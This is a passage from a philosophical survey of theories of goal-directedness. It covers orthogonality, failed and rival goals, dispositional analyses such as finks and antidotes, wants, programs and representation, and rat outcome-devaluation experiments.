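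The philosopher Robert Van Gulick had suggested that in a goal-directed system the connection between the disturbance and the restoring force must not be simple and direct. As a counterexample, Bedau proposed a steel bob on a rubber band, hanging from a balloon above an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall, with the length of the band depending on the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge. This device meets Van Gulick's condition but has no more of a goal than an ordinary pendulum.

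These machines show that complexity is not the missing condition, but they are a weaker objection to Sommerhoff than to Nagel. Sommerhoff's version concerns one pair of variables, the circumstance and the response that matches it. The temperature of the rubber band and the traffic on the bridge alter how the pendulum swings, but neither is matched to the displacement of the bob, so their independence from it is irrelevant.

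A different modification would bring a pendulum under Sommerhoff's definition: a sensor detects where the bob is and sets the current in two electromagnets, one on each side, so that they pull it towards the middle. Someone could cut the wire from the sensor and set the current by hand, so the displacement and the magnetic force are independent in the required way. An engineer could adjust the magnets so that, without gravity, this pendulum swung just as an ordinary one does on Earth. Only the magnetic pendulum would count as directed at the middle, although an onlooker could not tell the two apart. Orthogonality therefore depends on how a system is put together, not on how it moves. Sommerhoff could accept this, but it is awkward for anyone who hoped to recognise purpose by watching a system move.

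Nagel's condition also refers to the laws of nature that people know about. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, notes that Nagel accepted this relativity as an honest admission about the state of science. Nagel had already recognized a possible consequence in 1961, when he wrote that people before Newton regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed, and he left open whether the present distinction always has an "identifiable objective basis". It seems better to say that smoke never had a goal and people were mistaken. In that case the condition has to refer to the actual laws, known or not. But then the laws have to be distinguished from the arrangement of the parts, which is difficult in the case of the bowl.

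Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, finds orthogonality "somewhat obscure". He thinks no version of the system-property account has simultaneously excluded the marble, identified a single goal and allowed for goals that a system never reaches. He also doubts that the things philosophers call goal-directed form a natural kind, because we learn nothing about how a salmon finds its native stream from knowing how a tadpole becomes a frog. If he is right, the demand for a condition that sorts every case may have been a mistake. The counterexamples that Lowell Nissen published in 1981 and Douglas Ehring in 1984, as Tugby describes them, concern people who would give up and a bird that always misses, so they have more to do with failure than with independence.

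### Value as the missing condition

Bedau thought that goal-directedness requires value, which the marble lacks. A woodpecker's search for grubs is good for the woodpecker, and the governor is good for the people who use the engine, but nothing has to benefit when a marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl. Bedau imagined a creature whose organ of balance is a marble-like object in a bowl-like cavity. The object would move exactly as the marble does, but it would be part of a goal-directed system. Complexity alone would not make the system goal-directed, since a marble and bowl could be part of an elaborate solar system in which nothing has a goal.

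Something can benefit, in this sense, only if it has interests that do not depend on anyone else's. Water is good for a plant, even though the plant takes no interest in it. The whirlpool in an emptying bath also needs water to keep going, but the water is not good for it. This view excludes convection cells and flames from goal-directed systems more neatly than orthogonality does.

The example of the organ seems to me weaker than it first appears. The creature is directed at keeping its balance, and the marble has a function in that, but it doesn't follow that the marble has acquired a goal. The value condition also implies that a device that came together by accident and chased aircraft would have no goal if it benefited nobody, even though it did everything a missile does. Bedau offered value only as a necessary condition, and allowed in a note that it may be enough if an appropriate person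 believed or intended the system to be of value. For artefacts, at least, that brings back the intentions that Sommerhoff's definition left out.

### The organism or its surroundings

Even if orthogonality excluded every marble example, the symmetry between the hunter's aim and the pheasant's flight would remain. If the heater's output can vary independently of the heat loss, the reverse is also true. This leaves open why we should call the organism directed and not its surroundings.

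One could identify the directed party by looking for a connection that can be cut. Cutting the sensor's wire stops the heater from following the weather. The walls have no such wire, because they lose heat according to the temperatures on either side, and someone would have to rebuild or insulate them to change that. The heater is therefore the directed party. This test works well enough here, but it can't show whether a hunter or a pheasant is the directed party, since both have nerves that could be cut.

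Persistence works better as a criterion when there are two animals. If a gust carries a pigeon to the left, the falcon turns left and still catches it. If a gust carries the falcon to the left, the pigeon does not steer back into its path. Only the falcon compensates in favour of the catch, so the catch is the falcon's goal. This case does not depend on learning, unlike that of the hunter who adjusts to slower cartridges.

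It does depend on being able to correct course, which the snake cannot do once it has struck. The heater with the outdoor sensor does worse by this standard than the walls of the room. If someone insulates the walls when it is 0 °C outside, the heater keeps giving 2 kW and the room overheats. But if someone forces the heater up to 3 kW, the walls lose more heat as the room warms, and the temperature stops rising at 30 °C. Neither the heater nor the walls keep the room at 20 °C, but the walls respond to the error.

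Evolutionary biologists have a historical reason for treating organism and environment differently. In Darwin's theory, as Levins and Lewontin (1983) explain in *Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution*, the environment changes by laws of its own, and organisms come to fit it because some variants persist and others disappear. Hares became white because of the snow, not the reverse. Levins and Lewontin thought this picture too one-sided, since organisms also alter their surroundings, as beavers do when they dam a stream. A system-property account can't use this historical reason anyway, because its definition leaves out history.

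Sommerhoff could also decline to choose between the heater and the room and say that they are jointly directed at 20 °C, since his definition refers to the make-up of the physical system that contains both the response and the circumstance. This reading is consistent and suits the legs and trunk of someone walking, but it is harder to believe that a falcon and a pigeon are jointly directed at the pigeon's death.

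A recent theory does give the surroundings the directing role. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) defends "field theory", which follows Nagel on what goal-directed phenomena have in common but holds that something outside the organism directs it. The example is a dung beetle that steers by the pattern of polarised light in the sky. The theory attributes no intentions or desires to the light, which can direct the beetle without being directed at anything itself. If the beetle veers off course, the light does not shift to bring it back, so the beetle has to turn.

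## Missed, absent and rival goals, 1959 to 2024

Once we decide that the falcon, not the pigeon, is the directed party, we still have to say what the falcon is directed at. When it catches the pigeon, the obvious answer is the catch, but a falcon may hunt all morning and catch nothing. Okasha describes a salmon heading for the stream where it hatched, although the stream has dried up. Tugby discusses a machine from the 1943 essay on feedback that always overshoots its target and never recovers. All three seem to be directed at something they do not reach.

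Braithwaite's definition excludes behaviour that misses its goal, because it counts only conditions under which the causal chain ends in the outcome *G*. Nissen later called such accounts "trial and success" theories, because they require us to identify a goal by watching a system reach the same result in several ways. Taylor had briefly raised the problem in his 1950 rejoinder, and the philosopher Israel Scheffler developed it in 1959 and again in *The Anatomy of Inquiry* (1963).

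### The cat at the mousehole

Scheffler saw that Braithwaite could stop requiring the chain to reach *G* and ask only whether it would do so under some conditions. To show the problem with this weaker requirement, he described a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges. We would say that the cat is after a mouse, and its crouching would lead to one if a mouse came out and the cat sprang. But its crouching would also lead to cream if someone put a bowl within reach. In Braithwaite's terms, the set of conditions that lead from the crouch to a mouse has many members, and so does the set that leads to cream. The actual conditions include neither mouse nor cream, so they belong to neither set. The definition therefore treats the two outcomes alike, which Scheffler called the "difficulty of multiple goals".

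Unreached goals, missing objects and rival goals are separate problems. The overshooting machine fails to reach its goal, even though the lamp it steers by is there and the machine receives signals from it throughout. The salmon's stream is a missing object, which is a worse problem for theories based on feedback, because no signal can come from a stream that no longer runs. The problem of rival goals arises even when the behaviour succeeds. A falcon that catches a pigeon also scatters the flock and drops some feathers, but nobody thinks it was hunting in order to drop feathers.

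Watching a system for longer does not always settle which rival is the goal. Kodaj (2023) illustrates this in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology* with an imaginary rock, the Moon Stone. John Hawthorne and Daniel Nolan had suggested, roughly, that a thing is directed at an end if its path at every moment takes it there at least as fast as any other available path would. The Moon Stone falls towards the centre of the Earth in a way that meets this condition, except that every five seconds it jumps towards the Moon, covering 99.9 per cent of the remaining distance, or all of it once less than a kilometre is left. Starting from the Earth, it arrives on the third jump. Between jumps it moves exactly as a rock directed at the centre of the Earth would, so the suggested definition makes the centre of the Earth its goal for the whole trip, although if it has a goal, that goal is surely the Moon.

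### Light, oxygen and predators

In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright discussed a living case, freshwater plankton that change their depth during the day. He said that the goal of this movement is to keep the light around them roughly constant, and that experiments with artificial light can establish this. He thought the movement's function was to keep their oxygen supply constant, since oxygen normally varies with sunlight. Okasha corrects the biology, noting that light is the main cue but the benefit is probably something else associated with light, such as avoiding predators.

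In an undisturbed lake, the plankton's depth suits both the light and any dangers that vary with it, so an observer could not tell from their movements alone which of these they are directed at. A lamp can separate some of the possible goals. If it brightens the water without changing the oxygen, and the plankton sink, they are responding to the light rather than the oxygen.

The same kind of test gives a less clear result for the heater with the outdoor sensor. An ice pack on the sensor makes the heater overheat the room, so it keeps nothing of interest constant. The test works better for the plankton because they register the light where they are, and moving changes what they register. Wright's test works best for systems that sense what they hold steady. For other systems, it shows what they respond to, which may not be their goal.

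A lamp cannot separate an outcome from its own consequences. The falcon catches the pigeon, eats it and feeds its chicks. Okasha suspects that picking one link in such a chain as "the" goal is partly a matter of convention, as it is when biologists single out one effect of a trait as its function. Sommerhoff's different time scales make the choice a little less arbitrary. Suppose someone took away every pigeon as soon as the falcon caught it. The falcon would still turn after the next one, so its turns are matched to the catch, whether or not a meal follows. After some weeks it would probably hunt elsewhere, so its choice of hunting ground is matched to the meal. These are different responses, and they can have different goals.

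### What would have happened

Woodfield observed in 1976 that the natural way to account for a system's failure to reach its goal is to define goals by what the system would do rather than what it does. As Tugby points out, Sommerhoff had included such statements, which philosophers call counterfactuals, in his definition from the start. He could say that the cat would have sprung to the left if a mouse had run out to the left, and to the right if it had run to the right.

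Sommerhoff's 1950 wording requires the actual response and the actual circumstance to form a matched pair that brings about *G*. A cat at an empty mousehole catches nothing, so there is no such pair. To count the cat's behaviour as purposive, Sommerhoff would have to drop this requirement and ask only that the cat's make-up would produce matched pairs if mice appeared. He would lose little by doing so, since a capacity criterion should allow for unexercised capacities.

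The salmon case then poses little difficulty. The coenetic variable is the stream in which the fish hatched. It determined which scents the young fish learned, and therefore where the adult swims, and also where suitable spawning gravel would have been. If the fish had hatched in the next valley, it would have swum there. Drought has broken the connection between the hatching place and a usable stream, much as moving the food overnight breaks the connection for a trained rat, but the hatching place still determines where the fish swims.

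Sommerhoff also answers the cream example better than Braithwaite did, because he can treat the crouch itself as a response and ask what it is matched to. Suppose the cat heard scratching behind the skirting board. If the scratching had come from the far corner, the cat would be crouching there instead, and that is where a mouse would have come out. Where someone might later put down a bowl of cream makes no difference to where the cat crouches, so the crouching is not directed at cream, even though the cat is ready for it.

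This excludes very different rival goals better than similar ones. The cat would have crouched and sprung in the same way for a vole, and perhaps for a toy mouse on a string. Its behaviour after the spring might rule out the toy, since it will soon lose interest in it, but not the vole, which it will eat. The tests support something like "small edible animal" as the goal, and "mouse" is only our guess at which one lives behind the wall. I do not think this is a serious loss for a cat. It would be more serious for a person, who can look for one particular friend in a crowd and be disappointed to find the friend's twin.

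The remedy fails for the overshooting machine. If each correction turns it by 2.5 times its error, it will miss from every starting angle except a perfect one, so there is no range of conditions in which it would hit the lamp. It would succeed if someone reduced the multiple to 0.5, but that changes the machine's make-up, and almost any machine could do almost anything after suitable alterations. Sommerhoff could consistently reply that the machine is not directed at the lamp, just as the farmer's dance is not directively correlated to the rain. But this reply also implies that the patients with a damaged cerebellum, who spill their water on the way to the mouth, are not directed at drinking, which is hard to accept.

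### Finks, antidotes and mimics

Even for systems that sometimes succeed, it is difficult to state which counterfactuals make an outcome the goal. Tugby shows that philosophers met the same difficulty in defining dispositions, such as fragility and solubility. On the simple definitions, a thing is fragile if it would break when struck, and a cat is after a mouse if it would catch one that appeared, persisting if necessary. Both definitions have counterexamples of the same three types. Critics of the system-property account had described most of the counterexamples about goals at least a decade before the corresponding ones about dispositions appeared in the 1990s, but according to Tugby nobody had noticed how closely the two debates matched.

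A *fink* removes a property when it is tested. C. B. Martin introduced the term in 1994 with the example of a live wire attached to a machine that cuts the power as soon as a conductor touches the wire. The wire is live until then, yet no current would flow if a conductor touched it. Nissen's 1981 example has the same structure. Someone sets out to unlock a door but would give up after seeing that the lock looked intimidating. Opening the door was this person's goal, even though they would not persist until it opened.

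Nissen's example is less of a problem for Sommerhoff than for Nagel, whom Nissen was criticising. Sommerhoff's definition requires only *some* set of conditions in which response and circumstance match. The person would turn an ordinary lock to the left or to the right as it required, and that may be enough to meet the definition. But the example could be changed so that the person gives up more easily. Okasha points out that people often pursue a goal fleetingly and then do something else, or change their goal when an action fails. A student who would abandon an essay at the first difficulty is still writing an essay, even though there may be no range of difficulties that the student would overcome.

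An *antidote* is something external that blocks a disposition's effect without removing the disposition. A pile of uranium above a certain mass is disposed to undergo a chain reaction, and it keeps this disposition when engineers insert boron rods that absorb the radiation. Tugby applies the idea to goals by adapting Ehring's 1984 example of a bird of prey that systematically misses and usually only wounds its victims. In Tugby's version, the prey cast unusual shadows that disorient the bird during the attack. The bird's nerves, muscles and hunger are unchanged. It is still hunting to kill, but in these surroundings it would fail to kill however the prey ran.

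A *mimic* produces the effect without the property. David Lewis imagined a styrofoam dish that is not fragile but makes a noise when struck, which annoys a bystander so much that he tears the dish apart. The dish would break if struck, but not because it is fragile. Ehring's bird is also a mimic if we leave out the shadows. Its attacks persistently lead to a wounded animal, so by every behavioural test its goal is to wound, although its real goal is to kill.

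Applied strictly, Sommerhoff's definition makes a similar mistake about the overshooting machine. Suppose that the lamp is 10 or 20 degrees to one side. The machine turns 25 degrees in one case and 50 in the other:

| Error at the start | After a turn of 25 degrees | After a turn of 50 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 10 degrees | **15 degrees past the lamp** | 40 degrees past |
| 20 degrees | 5 degrees past | **30 degrees past** |

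The machine produces the two pairs in bold, and only in those does the error grow by exactly half. So the turn is directively correlated to the position of the lamp in respect of increasing the error by half. One of the turns that the machine never makes would have brought it within 5 degrees of the lamp. An engineer would call this a steering fault, but the definition has no term for a fault, so under it the behaviour counts as success at a different goal.

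Ehring's bird example is less decisive than the arithmetic. Ehring stipulates that the bird's real goal is to kill, and a defender of Sommerhoff may ask what makes this true. If the bird returns to a wounded animal and attacks until the animal dies or escapes, that behaviour supports the stipulation. If it wounds one animal and flies off satisfied, it is much less clear that it was trying to kill. The example is most convincing when we imagine that the bird has killing in mind or remember that its ancestors lived by killing, but neither consideration is available to a system-property account.

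### Unless an obstacle intervenes

Woodfield did not defend the system-property account himself, but he suggested how Braithwaite might deal with interference. On this proposal, behaviour is directed at *G* if it would have ended in *G* had there been no obstacles, and the absence of something essential counts as an obstacle. This seems to cover the intimidating lock, the shadows and even the missing mouse.

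The proposal depends on what counts as an obstacle. A complete list is impossible, because endlessly many things might stop a cat from catching a mouse, such as a closed door, a dog or a cramp. If an obstacle is instead anything that prevents *G*, the proposal amounts to the claim that *G* would happen unless something prevented it. Tugby observes that this is trivially true. It is true of a stone in a ditch, which would reach the Moon if nothing prevented it. Every system would then be directed at every outcome, and the proposal could not distinguish goals from other outcomes.

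A list is possible when the system is simple and someone has specified it in advance. The maker of a missile can state that it will reach any aircraft within a certain range that flies below a certain speed and releases no decoy flares. None of these terms is purposive, and engineers can test the claim. But the maker chose the conditions knowing what the missile was for. Someone who didn't know its purpose, and saw that it reached every flare, would have no reason to list flares as obstacles rather than targets.

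Another option is to count anything that disturbs a system's *normal* operation as an obstacle. For organisms, this requires a biological norm, and a definition without purpose terms would have to derive that norm from something other than the organism's goals.

### Holding the mechanism fixed

Lewis proposed a repair in 1997 that deals with finks. They usually work by changing something inside the object, so his definition depends on what the object would do if it kept the relevant inner property long enough to respond. The live wire counts as live because current would flow if it kept its power. Tugby defines the cat's goal in the same way. The cat is after a mouse if it would catch one provided that it kept certain psychological and physical properties in the meantime. Nissen's door is no longer a counterexample either, because the person would have opened it if the state that sent them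 there had lasted.

The parts of a heater that must stay the same are easy to name, since they are the sensor, the wire and the circuit. For the cat, the property that must stay the same is roughly its wanting the mouse, which is the kind of state Sommerhoff left out. Lewis avoids naming this property by requiring only that there be *some* inner property that would lead the cat to the goal if it persisted. This keeps the definition free of purpose terms, but some state of the cat's brain would also take it to a bowl of cream if that state persisted, so cream again counts as a goal. Naming the property would exclude the cream, but only by mentioning a desire.

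The repair also needs care with systems that succeed by changing internally. If every part of Ashby's homeostat were held fixed, its switches could not step, and it would never reach the setting that brings its magnets back. The repair must therefore hold the stepping mechanism fixed but let the setting change. Knowing this requires already understanding how the machine reaches its outcome, although that knowledge is mechanical and involves no purpose terms.

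Antidotes remain a problem. Ehring's bird keeps all its inner properties among the confusing shadows but still fails to kill. Sommerhoff could say that the bird has the capacity relative to surroundings without such shadows, just as he says that the heater has its capacity relative to a working mains supply. He would then have to explain why those surroundings count, when the bird may never have lived in them. If any surroundings were allowed, one could also find some in which the bird is directed at spreading an infection.

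### Counting successes

A more relaxed definition tolerates occasional interference. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman proposed in 2008 that a thing has a disposition if it would show the effect in "a suitable proportion" of the relevant cases. Tugby considers this one of the more promising recent suggestions. If we apply this definition to goals, the falcon would count as directed at catching pigeons because it would catch them in enough of the situations it might meet, and a few strange shadows would not matter.

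The proportion cannot be the same for everything. If a falcon catches one pigeon in five, it has the goal under a threshold of a tenth but not under a threshold of a half. A sperm cell hardly ever reaches an egg, and a threshold low enough to include it would also include a great many accidents. One also has to decide which situations to count and how to weight them, a difficulty Sommerhoff already faced when comparing a heater suited to Oslo with one suited to Cairo. Tugby notes that Barbara Vetter has raised a worry about triviality here too. If "suitable" means whatever proportion gives the right verdict, it makes the account trivial, just as "unless an obstacle intervenes" does.

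Sommerhoff's own comparison of matched and mismatched pairs suggests a better test than a fixed threshold. One can measure how much better the system does than it would with its responses shuffled, and this requires no purpose terms. Suppose the falcon repeated Monday's turns on Tuesday, when the pigeon took a different path, and caught one pigeon in a hundred this way. The gap between that and its actual rate of one in five would show that its steering is matched to the pigeon, even though it usually fails. The same comparison could show that a sperm cell's swimming is directed despite its tiny chance of success.

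Shuffling doesn't help identify the goal of a system that never reaches it. The bird that only wounds scores zero for killing whether or not anyone shuffles its attacks, and the overshooting machine comes closer to the lamp in one of the shuffled cases. Shuffling also can't distinguish between rival goals whose scores rise and fall together, since the falcon's steering also increases the number of feathers that fall. The repair therefore handles frequent failure, which is most of the failure in nature, but not systems that always fail.

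### Conditions that suit the kind

Another way to choose the relevant conditions is by the kind of organism. In *The teleological modal profile and subjunctive background of organic generation and growth*, Stovall (2024) aims to give a theory of meaning for descriptions of organisms as purposive. An organism's processes of development and growth would still be completed under a range of influences characteristic of its species. Stovall arranges these conditional facts in a two-dimensional array and uses it to account for some of the purposiveness of ferns, cacti, cheetahs and gazelles.

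The kind of organism matters because months without rain would kill most ferns but are part of an ordinary year for many cacti. A single list of obstacles would be wrong for one of them. Tying the conditions to the species also gives the expected result for Ehring's bird. If birds of its kind normally kill what they attack, one that only wounds its prey is a poor hunter rather than a successful wounder.

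The drawback is that the bird's goal now depends partly on other birds. Sommerhoff's definition is based on the make-up of the individual system, so it can apply to a device that came together by accident and belongs to no kind. Appealing to what is characteristic of a species also requires some account of which facts about the species count, since most sperm cells fail even though failing is not their function. Stovall can accept this more easily than Sommerhoff could, because explaining what purposive descriptions mean does not require replacing them with descriptions of physics.

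### Directedness as a real power

Tugby does not claim to have proved that counterfactual definitions cannot work, but he thinks they have failed often enough to justify trying something else. Many philosophers gave up trying to define dispositions when they ran into problems doing so. They hold that a disposition is a real property, or "power", directed at a certain effect whether or not the effect occurs. The counterfactuals are true because of the power and are evidence of it, but the power does not consist in them. Tugby suggests that goal-directedness is a power of this sort, which belongs to complex systems and is plastic and persistent.

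On this account, something can be goal-directed without ever reaching its goal. Salt that never touches water still has the power to dissolve, and Ehring's bird may have the power to kill though it never kills. The shadows interfere with the exercise of the power but don't remove it. Powers also come in degrees, which fits the idea that a falcon is more goal-directed than a thermostat.

Philosophers disagree about what a power's directedness is. Some compare it to the way a thought can be about something that does not exist. Others, including Tugby in earlier work, treat it as a relation between properties, such as being soluble and dissolving. Kroll (2017) takes it to be a basic fact that a disposition is a state "directed at the end" of producing its effect. The repair brings back the purpose terms that Sommerhoff hoped to replace, most openly in Kroll's version, on which nothing can replace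 them.

It may also make purpose too common. An electron has the power to repel other electrons, but Kodaj objects that it does not strive to repel them, and that there are no better or worse ways for it to do so. He concludes that being directed at an effect, as a power is, is not enough for having a goal. Tugby requires plasticity and persistence in order to exclude electrons. He admits that if the standard is low, most or all powers may count as goal-directed, and then the marble in its bowl could count again too.

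The theory explains less about rival goals than it first appears to. On this theory, the goal is whatever the relevant power is directed at. But the cat has a power to catch mice and a power to find cream, and the theory does not explain what makes its crouching an exercise of one and not the other. To find out, we would have to ask where the cat would have crouched if the scratching had come from somewhere else, which is Sommerhoff's question. On the theory, there is an answer even when no such test could reveal it. Whether that justifies relying on an undefined notion of directedness depends on how confident one is that the bird that always wounds is really trying to kill. Tugby is also unsure whether powers can cover goals that are impossible to achieve. In Ehring's example, a man tries to accelerate a spaceship beyond the speed of light. He certainly has that goal, but it is odd to credit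 him with a power to achieve it.

Okasha grants that hypothetical behaviour may help to identify a goal, but because of the same difficulties he thinks it better to stop defining goals by behaviour and look for an inner state that represents the goal. A salmon could have such a state even if its stream no longer runs.

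## Must the goal be represented? 1964 to 2022

Woodfield divided theories of purpose into "externalist" ones, which identify goal-directed behaviour by its outward form alone, and "internalist" ones, which refer to processes inside the system. Sommerhoff's definition falls between them. It depends on a system's make-up, but only on what that make-up would do, so a brain, a circuit and a chain of enzymes can all qualify. From the 1960s on, several philosophers and biologists argued that the definition was too permissive and that having a goal requires a particular kind of cause.

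### Wanting and its analogues

Woodfield (1976) argued in *Teleology* that goal-directed behavior is caused by a want or by an inner state sufficiently like one. In his view, our core concept of a goal is of something an agent wants to achieve, and a broader concept covers processes that come from states resembling wants. A missile has no desires, but something in its guidance system keeps it after an aircraft much as a desire keeps a falcon after a pigeon, so we extend the word "goal" to the missile.

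People can want things that never happen, so wants are a good starting point for defining goals. If a farmer dances for rain, rain is the farmer's goal on an account based on wants, though not on Sommerhoff's.

Nagel called this the intentional view and rejected it in his 1977 lectures. He objected that it cannot account for goals in organisms that have no beliefs or intentions, in parts of organisms, or in machines. Suppes agreed in his *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited and Other Essays*, mentioning protozoa and plants. Nagel did not think Woodfield's broader concept helped. If anything in a tadpole represents the adult frog, it is presumably some complicated part of the genetic material, and Nagel saw no useful sense in which that resembles a desire or a belief. Okasha thinks this objection is strong, since growing legs is not much like deliberately pursuing something.

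The missile is a better case for Woodfield. Its circuits resemble a desire in that they would turn the missile left if the aircraft went left and right if it went right, but they are made of different material from a falcon's brain and feel nothing. If the resemblance goes no further than steering, Sommerhoff's test already describes it, and the comparison with wanting explains only why we find the word "goal" natural.

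*Woodfield's Analysis of Teleology*, a critique that Cambridge University Press put online in 2022, denies that people desire every goal they have. A clerk may work towards a sales target that he thinks is stupid, for instance, though Woodfield could answer that the clerk wants to keep his job. The critique also attacks Woodfield's attempt to cover goals and functions with one formula, in which the end is always in some sense good. It argues that the formula has two meanings, because "good" means "desired" for a person's purpose and "beneficial" for a heart's function.

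### An evolved program

The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr attributed goal-directedness to a cause that tadpoles do have, a program. In 1974, as Nahas recounts, he declared that molecular biology and the language of computing had solved the problem of teleology. He adopted the word "teleonomic", which Colin Pittendrigh had coined in 1958, for any process or behaviour that "owes its goal-directedness to the operation of a program". The program is mainly genetic and evolved by natural selection over many generations. Each organism's cells use it as the organism develops and behaves.

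Mayr held that a teleonomic process also has an endpoint at which it stops. The cell division that makes eggs and sperm ends in cells with half the usual number of chromosomes, and a bacterium stops swimming where there is more oxygen. The program that encodes this endpoint exists before the process begins, so again no future cause is needed. Mayr accepted that feedback often makes such processes more precise, but denied that it was essential. To accommodate learning, he distinguished closed programs, whose instructions are fixed by the genes, from open ones, which experience can modify.

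Nagel thought the idea of an open program was obscure, and argued that Mayr's theory is too broad. When a doctor taps the tendon below the kneecap, the leg kicks. This reflex is as much the product of an evolved program as anything in the body, but nobody thinks the kick has a goal.

The example is less decisive than it looks, because the reflex may be directed at keeping the leg straight. The tap works by briefly stretching the thigh muscle, and when someone is standing, the same reflex helps to straighten a knee that has started to buckle. The doctor's hammer triggers it when the knee isn't buckling, just as an ice pack on the outdoor sensor triggers the heater when the weather isn't cold. But we discover whether the reflex has this goal by asking how it would respond to different stretches, not by reading the genes.

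Nagel's main complaint was that we judge confidently that a falcon is after a pigeon without having seen any program. He concluded that the judgement must rest on behaviour. Okasha replies that this confuses how we recognise something with what it is. People could pick out gold long before anyone knew of atomic numbers, but having 79 protons is still what makes an atom gold. Mayr could likewise say that behaviour is our evidence for a program and that the program is what makes a process goal-directed.

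Okasha rejects the theory anyway, because genomes do not work much like programs. Which genes a cell uses often depends on conditions around it, so the genome reacts to events at least as much as it starts them. In many turtles, for example, cool nests produce males and warm nests produce females. A defender could add "if warm, make a female" to the program, but with enough instructions of that form, any system that responds to its surroundings has a program, and the word no longer identifies a special kind of cause.

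### Behaviour that occurs because of where it leads

Another group of theories looks for the cause in the relation between the behaviour and its result. In *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964), the philosopher Charles Taylor, who is not the Richard Taylor of the 1950 exchange, argued that an animal's action can occur because the situation requires it for the animal's goal. Wright developed the idea in the 1970s into a formula with two conditions. A system does *B* for the sake of *G* if:

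1. *B* tends to bring about *G*.
2. *B* occurs because it tends to bring about *G*.

Philosophers call this account etiological because it defines purpose by what causes the behaviour. It requires no desire and no program. When the pigeon breaks left, a left turn by the falcon tends to lead to a catch, and this present fact affects the falcon's wings through its eyes and nerves. Perry had seen no reason to say that a thermostat acts "for the sake of" a constant temperature. Under Wright's second condition, that phrase adds the requirement that the result be part of the reason why the behaviour happens.

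However, a thing can persist because of its effects without being directed at them. The philosopher Christopher Boorse imagined a scientist who notices chlorine leaking from a hose but passes out before he can mend it. The leak tends to knock people out, and it continues because it does so. Boorse meant this as an objection to Wright's parallel theory of function, but it also works against the theory of goals, since the leak is not directed at keeping anyone unconscious. Sommerhoff's definition correctly excludes the leak because it is not matched to anything. The gas escapes in the same way wherever the scientist stands and however large the room is.

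Wright's "because" is difficult to spell out for the falcon without repeating Sommerhoff. The falcon turned left because left was the way to the pigeon, which seems to mean that it would have turned right if the pigeon had gone right. In other cases the "because" refers to the past. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes eggs out of the nest because doing so helped its ancestors survive. Wright's formula covers both kinds of case, which is convenient for a biologist, but where it depends on ancestors, it no longer defines purpose by how a system is organised now.

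### An inner stand-in for the goal

The philosopher Fred Adams, in work that began in 1979, and Roger Faber, in the 1980s, held that a goal-directed system must represent its goal. Adams combined this requirement with feedback. In his account, one state of the system represents the goal, and the system compares that state with information about the present situation and uses the difference to adjust what it does next. A thermostat set to 20 °C works this way. The machine that always overshoots the lamp does too, so its goal is to face the lamp, however badly it turns. The same reasoning applies to the patients who spill their water.

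The heater with the outdoor sensor never compares the room's temperature with anything, so it has no goal on this account, although it keeps the room at 20 °C more exactly than the thermostat does. Adams could accept that. Bacteria that make less isoleucine when it is plentiful are a harder case for him, because nothing in the cell seems to represent the right amount. If the strength with which isoleucine binds to the enzyme it slows counts as representing that amount, then the curve of a bowl might as well count as representing the bottom to a marble.

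Even in the thermostat, it is not obvious what determines which temperature is represented. Suppose that someone has fitted the dial crookedly, so that it points to 20 when the thermostat holds the room at 22 °C. The printed number reflects what the manufacturer intended, which a definition without intentions cannot use. Without the number there is only a spring under tension, and the natural way to determine which temperature the spring represents is to find the one at which the thermostat would stop correcting. The representation was supposed to identify the goal when behaviour could not, but here we have to identify what is represented by how the thermostat would behave.

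Philosophers of mind have tried to explain representation in physical terms. According to *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics*, the most popular approach relied on correlation. Smoke carries information about fire because the two occur together, and a brain state might likewise carry information about frogs. This approach suits perception better than goals, since a goal not yet reached doesn't exist for a brain state to correlate with.

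Teleosemantics, which dates from the mid-1980s, explains representation by biological function. A state in the salmon might represent its native stream because that state's function is to bring the fish there. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, explain that in the classical version, a trait's function is whatever its earlier instances did that led natural selection to favor them. This gives the salmon a goal without mentioning a mind, but it makes the goal depend on history. A device assembled by accident would represent nothing, and so would pursue no goal, even if it chased aircraft. Adopting Nagel's view that functions depend on goals would remove the dependence on history but make the account circular.

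### Rats that stop pressing

Psychologists have found a way to test for one kind of representation. Hungry rats will learn to press a lever for food, but they could learn this in two ways. A rat may learn that pressing brings a pellet, and press because it wants one. Alternatively, the food may strengthen a link between the sight of the lever and the movement of pressing, so that seeing the lever triggers the movement without any state that represents a pellet. Psychologists call the second kind of pressing a habit and reserve "goal-directed" for the first, a much narrower use of the term than Nagel's or Sommerhoff's.

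The psychologists C. D. Adams and Anthony Dickinson separated the two in 1981. Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, describe a design in which each rat received sugar pellets and grain pellets, one kind for pressing the lever and the other regardless of what it did. Training was short. Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, reports that the rats earned 50 pellets at one per press, then 50 more at an average of one per nine presses.

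The experimenters then removed the lever and made the rats ill after they ate one kind of pellet, until they refused it. For some rats this was the pellet they had earned, and for others it was the free one. When the experimenters put the lever back, pressing it no longer produced food. The rats that refused the earned pellet pressed less than those that refused the free one.

Both groups had been ill, so illness alone cannot explain the difference. Punishment cannot explain it either, because no rat ever pressed the lever and got a pellet it disliked. The rats must have combined two things they had learned separately, that pressing brought this kind of pellet and that this kind of pellet was now bad. A simple link between lever and movement contains nothing about pellets, so a change in the pellets would not affect it.

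Plasticity and persistence could not have shown this. A rat pressing from habit may start from any corner of the cage, use either paw, and return to the lever when someone pushes it away. Its movements are matched to the lever's position with respect to getting food, so it meets Sommerhoff's definition. Devaluing the outcome changes only what the outcome is worth to the rat, leaving the lever and the cage as they were. It also helps distinguish between rival goals. If pressing falls when sugar is spoiled but not when grain is, the rat was pressing for sugar rather than for food in general.

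Longer training can change the result. In a 1982 study, Adams let some rats earn 100 pellets and others 500, at one per press, before making the pellets repulsive. In the test without food, Nelson reports, the rats that had earned 100 pressed less than rats whose pellets remained good, but the rats that had earned 500 pressed as much as ever. The 500-pellet rats had learned to dislike the pellets, since they cut down once pressing delivered them again, but they didn't use this knowledge until they had tasted the result. An observer who saw only the training would have had no reason to think that the more practised rats had lost a goal.

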